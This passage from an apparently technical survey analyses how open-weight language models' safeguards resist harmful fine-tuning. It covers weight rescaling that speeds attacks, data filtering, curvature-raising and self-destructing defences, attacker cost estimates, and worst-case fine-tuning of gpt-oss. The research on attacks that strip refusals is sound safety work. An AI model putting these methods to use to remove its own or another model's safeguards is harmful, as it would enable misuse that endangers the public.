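At a learning rate of 0.01, the second release resists training almost 400 times as long as the first, but raising the rate to 100 removes the difference. A tester who used only the lower rate would therefore overestimate the second release's advantage.

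The attacker can't change the distance by choosing a learning rate, but can change it by rewriting the weights. Multiplying $a$ by 100 turns the second release into the first, and the output stays the same because $b$ is zero. This moves the weights by 9.9, outside any ball the developer could have claimed to protect. The claim about the ball remains true, but it doesn't cover this easy attack. A step budget has the opposite problem, because the rewriting takes no training steps.

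The nearest goal is about $1/a$ away from $(a,0)$ when $a$ is large, so no radius above zero is safe for every version of this model. Dividing the distance by the length of the weight vector makes the versions differ even more. The relative distance to the goal is 1 per cent from $(10,0)$ and about 1,300 per cent from $(0.1,0)$.

Adam reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Its first step moves $b$ by roughly the learning rate in both releases, so the product becomes about $10\eta$ in one and $0.1\eta$ in the other. These products differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

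### The same freedom in larger networks

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied this freedom in ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs. This divides the gradient for the first layer by $\alpha$ and multiplies the gradient for the second by $\alpha$.

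Their work concerned generalisation, not tampering. Many researchers believed that a model does better on new data if its training ended at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with some curvature, there is an equivalent model with arbitrarily large curvature. They also considered the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights, which norm-ball defences try to control. Shrinking the first layer until its length equals the radius brings into the ball a model whose first layer is all zeros and whose output is constant. The highest loss in the ball is then at least as high as that of the best constant model, even though the model at the centre works as well as before.

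*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats this result as a critical limitation of the flat-minimum hypothesis. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) addresses it with a measure that multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights, so that the effects of rescaling cancel. That makes sense for predicting performance on new data, where equivalent models should get equal scores, but it doesn't help with tampering. In the two-weight model, each weight's curvature times the weight squared is zero at both releases, yet at a learning rate of 0.01 an attack takes 1 step on one release and about 390 on the other.

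Most language models don't use plain ReLU layers, but their attention layers can also be rescaled exactly. These layers compare words by multiplying two lists of numbers, each produced by its own weight matrix. Only the products matter, so scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change the output.

In the October 2026 paper that defined hitting time, Rosati and colleagues show that, under plain gradient descent, training a model rescaled in this way is equivalent to training the original with a learning rate $\alpha^2$ times smaller for one group of weights and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the other. An attack family therefore already includes this kind of rewriting if the attacker can choose a separate learning rate for each group of weights, but not if one learning rate applies to the whole model.

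### A ceiling on guarantees

Suppose a developer computes a guarantee $B$ from some quantity $\gamma$, and rewriting the weights leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. Every equivalent version of the model then gets the same guarantee, so it has to be true of the version that is fastest to attack. Rosati and colleagues write this as

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{g\in G}\ \tau^{\epsilon}\big(T_g(\theta);A\big),$$

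where $G$ is a set of rewritings that preserve the outputs and $T_g(\theta)$ is the weights after rewriting $g$.

The ceiling applies to anything a developer measures from the outputs alone, such as the refusal rate or the score on hazardous questions. In the two-weight model, the ceiling is one update, the lowest possible. For any learning rate $\eta$ the attacker uses, the version with $a=1/\sqrt{\eta}$ reaches the goal in one update, so no quantity that ignores $a$ can support a guarantee of more than one. In other models, the ceiling could be high if every equivalent version were slow to attack.

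This argument doesn't apply to quantities that change under rewriting, such as curvature. They can support a guarantee for the exact weights the developer published. But if the attack family allows rewriting before training, the guarantee again has to hold for the fastest-training version the attacker can reach.

### Why removing information is not enough

It is natural to think that a model which knows nothing about a subject will take a long time to learn it. Rosati and colleagues test this idea with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. They consider two versions of it:

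- **Between the dangerous data and the weights.** If a developer leaves a randomly drawn dataset out of training and nothing else in the process depends on it, this is zero.
- **Between the correct answers and the model's internal activations.** If this is zero, nobody can read the activations in any way that beats guessing from how common each answer is. This is a stricter standard than a low test score, which may only mean that the model hides what it knows.

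The one-weight model from the first section meets both standards but does not resist the attack. Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the correct answer be $X$, and let the model compute $aX$. At $a=0$ the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The developer never trained $a$, so the weight contains no information about the dangerous data. Since $X^2=1$, the loss on every example is again $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, and one step at a learning rate of 1 reduces it to zero. The same model could have other weights that perform useful tasks, and the attack would not change them.

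Mutual information describes what the released model reveals now. Hitting time depends on how the outputs change when the weights change, and in this example the derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is the correct answer. Similarly, a language model trained on no virology may have learned cell biology and the conventions of scientific writing from other documents, which would help it learn virology quickly.

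Zero information doesn't imply fast recovery either. If the two-weight model starts at $(0,0)$, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, though an attacker could nudge them first.

In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues attached a small classifier to a frozen language model with 160 million weights and set it up so that its activations held exactly zero information about the topic of a news article. They multiplied a frozen layer by a scale $s$, which left the released outputs unchanged, and then trained the classifier at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. At $s=1$ it typically reached 70 per cent accuracy after one update. At $s=0.125$ it took 11 updates, at $s=0.03$ about 136, and at $s=0.015$ it had still not reached 70 per cent after 500. They also proved that dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ restores the original training path exactly. At $s=0.015$, a learning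 rate of 444 would therefore bring the classifier to 70 per cent after about one update.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT-tiny to recognize news topics, then scrubbed two of the topics from its activations until it could barely tell them apart. The scrubbed model relearned the distinction in 280 updates, but an equivalent version with rescaled attention weights needed only 25. They used a single random seed. They tried three learning rates for each version, and the highest worked best for both, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

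### Ten thousand updates against filtered models

The best evidence that removing information does help comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training data of some of them to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on such topics. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed. Every version of the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

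O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but found that many of them can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw only the options. They therefore discarded the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent, the strongly filtered one 35 per cent and the weakly filtered one 34 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. General abilities were about the same with and without filtering.

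A filtered model might also score badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 harmless texts in that format. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the 24,453 papers behind the benchmark. Each attack made two passes through the papers, for a total of 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other defences. The longest earlier attack they found on hazardous biology knowledge in language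 models of at least a billion weights ran for 3,000 updates, with one example per update.

The researchers say that 10,000 updates is not very many and that other kinds of attack would probably recover more knowledge. They did not rewrite the weights before training.

### The retest

Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model, rescaled the attention weights of each in one direction, and trained all four versions for 293 updates at the same learning rate. They repeated each run with three random orders of the training data.

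| Model | Median updates to 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the advantage of filtering. The rescaled filtered model learned as fast as the original unfiltered one and ended with the same score. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction slowed its learning, so it took longer to reach 60 per cent than the original filtered model and appeared more resistant, although it had lost no knowledge.

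Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights happened to represent the model. Later in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion, because the two groups ran very different attacks.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Scientific papers | The benchmark's own questions and answers |
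| Updates | 10,000 | 293 |
| Examples per update | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 4 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00025 |
| Test questions | Without the giveaways | With the giveaways |

The optimizers probably differed too. The retest used plain gradient descent, where the effect of rescaling grows with the square of the scaling factor. The learning rate in *Deep Ignorance* is typical of Adam, which would weaken the effect, as it does in the two-weight model. Nobody has shown how much the same rescaling would speed up the original attack.

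The choice of questions matters even more, because a model can score well on the training questions by memorizing 1,172 answers. The held-out questions are therefore a better test of recovered knowledge. The rescaled filtered model scored 54 per cent on them, about what other models achieve without seeing the question, so it may have learned which answers look right. It also scored 6 points below the original unfiltered model, but 100 questions and three runs are too few for either this gap or its absence to mean much.

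The comparison is also incomplete because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. An attacker would pick the fastest version of whichever model the developer released, so the benefit of filtering is the difference between the fastest filtered version and the fastest unfiltered one. The unfiltered model might also have become faster if they had tried to speed it up, and filtering would then still have delayed the attacker somewhat.

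*Deep Ignorance* therefore supports a claim only about the attacks it tested: the filtered models withstood four long runs on a particular collection of papers, at one learning rate. The retest shows that attack speed on these models depends partly on something filtering doesn't control, so a developer can't treat the 10,000 updates as a robust guarantee. It doesn't show whether the filtered models would regain their missing knowledge within 10,000 updates if they were rescaled first. Testing that would require repeating the long attack on rescaled versions of both models and scoring them on the questions without giveaways.

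### Slowing down training on purpose

A developer can rewrite a model's weights as a defence if doing so makes the model slower to train. Rosati and colleagues did this in the February 2026 paper that contains the learning-rate sweep. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), increases the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs.

High curvature in one direction can slow training in all the others. Suppose the attacker's loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction the attacker needs and 1,000,000 in another. Plain gradient descent diverges along the steep direction if the learning rate exceeds 0.000002. At half that rate, covering 90 per cent of the distance in the useful direction takes about 2.3 million updates. In a real model, updates that small may also be rounded away.

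SpecDef raises the curvature by multiplying the largest singular values of the weight matrices in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef also adds layers that compensate for the change, so the model computes the same function. Preparing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most 1 point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

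With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every attempt to retrain an unlearned Llama model on hazardous biology broke the model within about 13 updates on average, at all five learning rates. Its errors in predicting ordinary text at least doubled, and its score on the biology questions stayed near or below chance. Optimizers designed to cope with curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. But a smaller $\alpha$ can help the attacker. With one such optimizer, Muon, the model reached 60 per cent after 316 updates without the defence and after 140 with $\alpha=1{,}000$, although the number varied widely between runs.

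The defence has a serious drawback for ordinary users, because it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. It also doesn't guarantee a lower bound on hitting time, the number of updates an attack needs. The convergence results that Rosati and colleagues cite give a number of updates that is enough for training to succeed. Higher curvature raises that number, but the results don't prove that a given attack needs that many.

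### What an informed attacker pays

The same paper contains two theorems about the limits of this approach. Both concern feed-forward networks, in which data passes through a fixed sequence of $n$ weight matrices with simple functions in between.

The first shows that a defender who preserves the model's outputs can raise the curvature without limit only by rewriting the weight matrices. This holds if the training inputs have bounded size and if the functions between the matrices, along with their first two derivatives, hardly amplify differences in their inputs.

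The second gives the price of undoing such a rewriting. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended network. Then for every whole number $k$ there is a network that computes the same function, has at most $(k-1)n$ additional linear layers, and has no singular value above

$$M^{1/k}.$$

The size of the model grows in proportion to $k$, while the defender's advantage shrinks to its $k$-th root. If $M$ is one million, adding two layers for each original one reduces it to 100. If $M$ were one trillion, the attacker would need to add five layers for each original one to get the same result. Squaring the strength of the defence therefore only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

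Rosati and colleagues measured how much harder SpecDef makes an attack, applying it to all the layers of a model with 360 million weights. By their estimate, an attacker who knew about the defence had to make the model about four times larger to undo an $\alpha$ of 100,000, and about ten times larger to undo one of 10 million. At the higher setting, each training update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and the model needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Without the defence, the model's refusals disappeared within ten updates.

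The second theorem bounds singular values, not the number of updates, so the claim that the attacker regains the original training speed rests on these experiments. Extending the result from feed-forward networks to language model architectures requires further technical conditions. The result also depends on the attacker recognizing the defence. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work, or who copies a standard training script without understanding it, would face the full slowdown.

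Rosati and colleagues claim that every defence that works by lengthening training is open to this attack, but the theorems prove this only for defences that raise curvature while keeping the outputs the same. For other ways of slowing an attacker, such as starting the attacker far from any harmful model or where gradient descent gets stuck, the paper offers earlier results and practical arguments but no proof. The theorems also don't cover data filtering, because it changes what the model has learned. Rewriting the weights can speed up training on new examples, but the attacker still has to supply them.

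## If the attacker may train without limit, what still constrains them?

No possible safeguard can resist unlimited training. A developer might want to claim such resistance because the alternatives, limiting distance or training steps, both leave out attacks that someone with open weights can carry out. Rewriting the weights can also get around either limit.

### Why no safeguard survives every budget

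The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds the released weights can overwrite them with random numbers.
2. Training from random numbers can produce a model that is both harmful and capable.
3. An attacker with an unlimited budget can carry out that training.

Let $A_0$ be the attack that overwrites the weights and trains from scratch, and let $\theta^*$ be the model it produces. Then $A_0(\theta)=\theta^*$ whatever the developer released, so

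$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}} H\big(A(\theta)\big)\;\ge\; H(\theta^*)\quad\text{for every } \theta\in\Theta.$$

The release $\theta$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every release fails the test, and a claim about unlimited training can't distinguish an excellent safeguard from none. But this attacker didn't benefit from the release, so a developer loses nothing by excluding such people from the claim. A useful claim needs a cap on training that is low enough to exclude them.

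Nobody can make an attacker start from the released weights, so the attack family includes overwriting them, even if someone might object that this isn't fine-tuning. If the family contained only gradient descent from the released weights, a release could in principle trap the attacker forever, as the two-weight model does at $(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero. The second premise is also safe for any ability that an existing model has, because somebody has already trained such a model.

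The third premise is weaker than it looks. People usually measure a budget in computing, and training also takes data and skill.

Data hardly constrains an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the Llama-3 family on 51 harmful requests with answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while models without their safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent.

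An attacker who can train without limit may still be constrained by data. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out, and more passes through the same articles might never do so. The impossibility argument therefore does not rule out a claim that allows unlimited updates but limits the attacker's data. Such a claim would be hard to justify for biology, because the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks are published. It would be easier to justify where the important data is secret or takes an expert to assemble.

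Skill limits how many people can carry out an attack. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers into four groups: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. But they point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. They also say that the largest models are harder to fine-tune and run, so misuse of these is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That barrier is not very high. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version of Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, on eight graphics processors. AI coding agents can also do a growing share of the engineering.

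### The cheapest alternative

Henderson and colleagues compared the cost of attacking a released model with the cost of starting from random weights. An attacker has other options too and will presumably take the cheapest. Let $C(\theta,p)$ be the lowest cost of reaching harmful performance $p$ from the release, and $C_{\text{alt}}(p)$ the lowest cost of reaching it without the release. The attacker then pays

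$$\min\{\,C(\theta,p),\; C_{\text{alt}}(p)\,\}.$$

A safeguard can raise only $C(\theta,p)$. Once that exceeds $C_{\text{alt}}(p)$, the cost of the best alternative, strengthening the safeguard further makes no difference. $C_{\text{alt}}(p)$ is therefore a natural cap on the attacker's spending, and the attack family contains every attack that costs less, whatever its method.

How far below this cap do present safeguards fall? The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* made 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, with a model of 6.9 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, that takes

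$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3\times10^{8})\approx1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations. Training the same model from scratch on 550 billion tokens takes about $2.3\times10^{22}$, or 1,800 times as many.

If a rented graphics processor sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, both plausible figures for an Nvidia H100, the attack takes under nine hours and costs about $22. A 2026 forum essay put the cost of the same 10,000 updates at roughly $200. Slower hardware or an inefficient set-up could account for much of the ninefold difference, and either sum is small next to the wages of whoever collects the papers and runs the training. The filtered models withstood this attack, so both figures are for a failed attempt. The cost of a successful attack is unknown, and it may be lower for someone who rewrites the weights first.

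The next table extends the estimate to larger models. It assumes that the attacker still needs 300 million tokens and that the developer trains on 80 tokens per weight, the ratio in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Weights | Computing for the attack | Price | Computing for training from scratch | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | $22 | 2.3 × 10²² | $40,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | $220 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
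| 700 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | $2,200 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | $400 million |

The compute needed for the attack grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the compute needed to train from scratch grows with the square of that number, so a safeguard can make more difference on a larger model. The attacker may not need the same number of tokens at every size, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. In that case the attack would take less compute than the table shows. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these the calculation should count only the weights in use.

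Attackers also gain more from removing the safeguards of a larger model. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's score on the WMDP biology questions by the share of dangerous biology requests it complied with. For most of the original models, this product stayed below 0.05 at every size. With the safeguards removed, it rose steadily from the smallest Llama-3 model to the largest, because compliance was high throughout and the larger models knew more.

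Some published budgets are already above the cap for a small model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, collects descriptions of attackers from company policies and security research. The policy of the AI company Magic imagines someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. RAND, a research organisation, describes a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, though it had the theft of model weights in mind. At the prices above, $10,000 buys 460 times the computing of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and $1 million would pay for training the 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch 25 times. No safeguard on a model that size could stop Magic's attacker. (The $40,000 leaves out salaries, data and failed runs, so the true cost of starting again is higher, perhaps by a lot.)

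### Other models as alternatives

Few attackers would train from scratch, because they can use someone else's open model for free. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities available cheaply elsewhere. By that reasoning, if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is close to zero and the new model's safeguard does not protect anyone.

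That may be correct about a single release, but it is a poor general rule. Every developer could point to the others' unprotected models, and none would have a reason to protect its own. Small increases in capability also add up over successive releases, as Tse and colleagues warn. A developer would do better to report the cost of breaking the safeguard and the cost of the alternatives as two separate figures. The second figure will matter least for a model that is more capable than every other open model, which is also where a safeguard can do the most good.

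Distillation is a third alternative. The attacker trains a weaker open model on the answers of a stronger one, which may be available only through a hosted service. This requires useful answers from the stronger model, and its provider can refuse harmful requests and close suspicious accounts. Distillation may also not work very well. OpenAI researchers trained their own open-weight model on a stronger internal model's successful solutions to hacking exercises, and the open-weight model improved by at most four percentage points. That was one attempt in one field, and distillation may do better where the weaker model lacks facts rather than general competence.

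These costs change with time, so a cap in dollars needs a date. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell fourfold each year, the $40,000 in the table would be about $600 after three years. Cheaper hardware also lowers the cost of attacking the release, so the ratio of training cost to attack cost may change less than either cost does.

### A model that must stay useful

The second natural cap concerns what the attacker ends up with. A malicious attacker wants a model that still works, so a claim can restrict itself to outcomes in the set

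$$\mathcal{U}=\{\theta' : U(\theta')\ge u\},$$

where $U$ measures general ability and $u$ is the least that would be of use. Unlike a step budget or a norm ball, this set doesn't depend on the attacker's optimizer, learning rate or data. Nobody has to enforce it either, since attackers who end up outside it have defeated themselves.

Usefulness can't be the only limit, though. For any safeguard that a developer adds after the main training, the set contains the model from before the safeguard, or a version trained to be helpful with everything. It also contains whatever an attacker could train from scratch. What the developer can hope to show is

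$$R_c(\theta)\cap\mathcal{U}\cap\mathcal{H}=\varnothing,$$

where $R_c(\theta)$ is every model that an attacker can reach from the release at a cost of at most $c$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is every model harmful enough to count. In words, no affordable attack gives a model that is both harmful and useful.

Setting the threshold $u$ at an absolute level tied to the harm in question makes more sense than setting it relative to a model's performance. A model that has become bad at science is still useful to someone who wants fluent scam emails, but not to someone who wants help with a laboratory protocol. TamperBench sets $u$ relative to the original model, with a 10 per cent limit. Under such a rule, a defence that has removed a third of the model's ability, as VAA did on Zephyr, passes almost automatically, because the released model is already below $u$. Setting $u$ relative to the released model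 avoids this, but $u$ then drops whenever the defence does more damage.

The choice of test also affects which attackers count as successful. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning away the safeguards barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions but typically lowered scores on open trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. A method that edits the weights without training removed the refusals and left the quality of answers about the same. A usefulness condition therefore excludes some careless fine-tuning even when there is no defence, but it doesn't exclude better methods.

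### Defences that make the attacker break the model

Self-destructing defences rely on the usefulness condition because they aim to leave the attacker with a ruined model. The survey by Zloczower and colleagues covers three, each of which ties harmful training to a different kind of damage.

| Defence | What the developer ties together | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Progress on harmful examples and losses on ordinary ones | The two gradients remain opposed as the attacker moves the weights |
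| SDD | Harmful requests and fluent answers on unrelated subjects | Untraining those answers damages fluent answers in general |
| CTRAP | One simulated harmful step and collapse into a fixed error message | Real attacks move the weights much as the simulated step does |

**SEAM.** Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from a simple fact about gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on ordinary examples, $L_b$, to approximately

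$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\;\approx\;L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a^\top g_b .$$

If the attacker's gradient $g_a$ and the gradient on ordinary tasks $g_b$ point in opposing directions, $g_a^\top g_b$ is negative and the attacker's step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore adds the cosine of the angle between them to the training loss. It also raises the loss on harmful data, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. Finally, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

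SEAM only slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four standard tests of ordinary ability, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues then ran attacks of 250 updates on 1,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, the average fell below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. When they removed the cosine term from the defence, attacks had little effect on ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

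They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 per cent while its average ability stays above 30 per cent. This is a demanding standard for a defence, since the attacker can lose two fifths of the model's ability and still succeed. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. In another test, they built the defence from seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7 per cent with ability at 49.7 per cent, just enough to count as compromised. At higher learning rates, harmfulness fell below 2 per cent.

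Unless the gradients for harmful training and ordinary ability point in exactly opposite directions, some direction lowers both losses at once, and an attacker who wants to preserve ordinary ability could follow it. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also held up when the attacker tried to protect ordinary performance, or mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. In the most heavily mixed dataset, harmfulness reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Ability fell only from 50.9 to 50.8 per cent, so the defence worked by resisting the harmful training and not by self-destruction. They leave to future work the attack a determined person would want, one designed to pursue a specific harm while preserving capability.

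In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good but unrelated answers, such as a note about a novelist in reply to a request for help with bullying. They checked that no answer was accidentally relevant. They reason that fine-tuning towards harmful answers must lower the probability of the model's earlier answers, so if those were well written, the model should get worse at writing well.

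After malicious fine-tuning, a Llama-2 chat model protected by SDD fell from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent on a broad exam of knowledge, where guessing gives 25. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, its score rose to 49.1. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model after the same malicious training, so it is unclear how much of the fall SDD caused. Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it shows only that general ability falls under some settings of a much simplified model, not that SDD brings a real model into those settings. The last step in the reasoning is doubtful, because a model could learn to stop talking about novelists when someone asks about bullying and still talk about them well otherwise.

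Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed *CTRAP* for hosted fine-tuning, with uploads of at most 500 examples. After Google's Gemma2-9B was trained on 500 harmful examples, the protected model gave harmful answers to 11.3 per cent of requests and the undefended one to 65.5 per cent. Yi and colleagues intend the damage to the model to increase as harmful training continues, which should make harmful answers rarer. But the rate rose with larger uploads, from below 3 per cent for up to 300 examples to 7.2 per cent at 400 and 11.3 per cent at 500. The defence also depends on the size of the simulated step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 2.2 per cent at the best step size and above 10 per cent at a tenth or ten times that size.

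All three share a further weakness when the weights are open. Wang and colleagues say that a model SEAM has destroyed is extremely hard to restore. That may stop an attacker who uses a hosted service, but someone who downloaded the weights still has the original file. If the model collapses, they lose one training run and can try again with a lower learning rate or different data. Self-destruction adds to the work of finding an attack that succeeds, and a claim should count it as part of the attacker's effort.

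### Assuming that the safeguard fails

A developer can break its own safeguard and measure what an attacker would get, instead of asking whether an attacker can break it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This last assumption applies the cap from the beginning of the section, since an attacker who could train such a model would not need the release.

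Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser. The training data were public and internal datasets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises in which it had access to a terminal.

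They compared the results with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model is at that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests some other open model came close. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. Its hacking ability hardly changed, and without hints it solved none of the exercises set in a realistic network. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release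 might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably underestimated the worst that other open models could do, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other choices make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The specialist datasets were small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not train the model on the biology documents it had filtered out. One team's best attack gives only a lower bound on the true worst case, despite the paper's title. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars might have gained much of it.

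If a study of this kind finds that the broken model gives an attacker little that wasn't already available, it doesn't matter how long the safeguard lasts. But that finding depends on the models used for comparison, and the available models have changed since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level.

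*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) later applied the same idea to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, whose developers had left hazardous data out of its training. It found that fine-tuning may recover the missing abilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple predictor attached to the model's internal activations could estimate how mutations affect a virus, and how virulent it is, about as well as it could with a model trained on unfiltered data. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, wrote in November 2026 that developers should treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training or tools.

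### Ordinary users and determined attackers

A cap based on the attacker's alternatives makes no sense for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails, because the company isn't trying to cause harm and so has no alternatives to compare. The relevant set is the fine-tuning jobs that people actually run, with their usual data, learning rates and lengths. A developer can sample these jobs to estimate how often the safeguard fails. A step budget is also reasonable here.

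Dombrowski and colleagues treat the deliberate and accidental cases as separate threat models. They use their 51 harmful examples for the deliberate case, and sets of 50 and 1,000 examples with only safe answers for the accidental one. A developer who reports only the second kind of test has shown nothing about determined attackers. The budget for a determined attacker should be the cost of the cheapest alternative. Within that budget, the test should allow every method and as much harmful data as the money can buy, and an attack should count only if the model remains useful.

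The usefulness condition also protects ordinary users from the defence, because a self-destructing model must not collapse when a hospital or a security firm trains it on sensitive but legitimate material. Wang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The SEAM model's general ability rose from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent, and the model still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests.

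The two cases overlap in practice. As Dombrowski and colleagues point out, a well-meaning user may publish a model without knowing that its safeguards are weaker, and malicious users can then pick it up. Even a very low failure rate can matter for a popular model. If a model had three million downloads a month and one in 100,000 led to a published version with broken safeguards, about thirty such versions would appear each month, and an attacker would need to find only one.

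## When does protection against one set of attacks extend to another?

A developer can't run every attack that costs less than some cap, let alone train against all of them, so they pick a smaller set of attacks $S$ and hope that the protection extends to the set $T$ that attackers use. Two simple bounds show when this hope is justified. Most practical experience with this problem comes from an older field, which studies attackers who alter a model's inputs instead of its weights.

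### Two bounds

Let $H_S$ be the worst harm that any attack in $S$ can cause, and $H_T$ the same for $T$. If every model that an attacker can reach through $T$ is also reachable through $S$, then

$$H_T \le H_S,$$

because a maximum over fewer models can't be higher. Protection against $S$ then carries over to $T$ in full.

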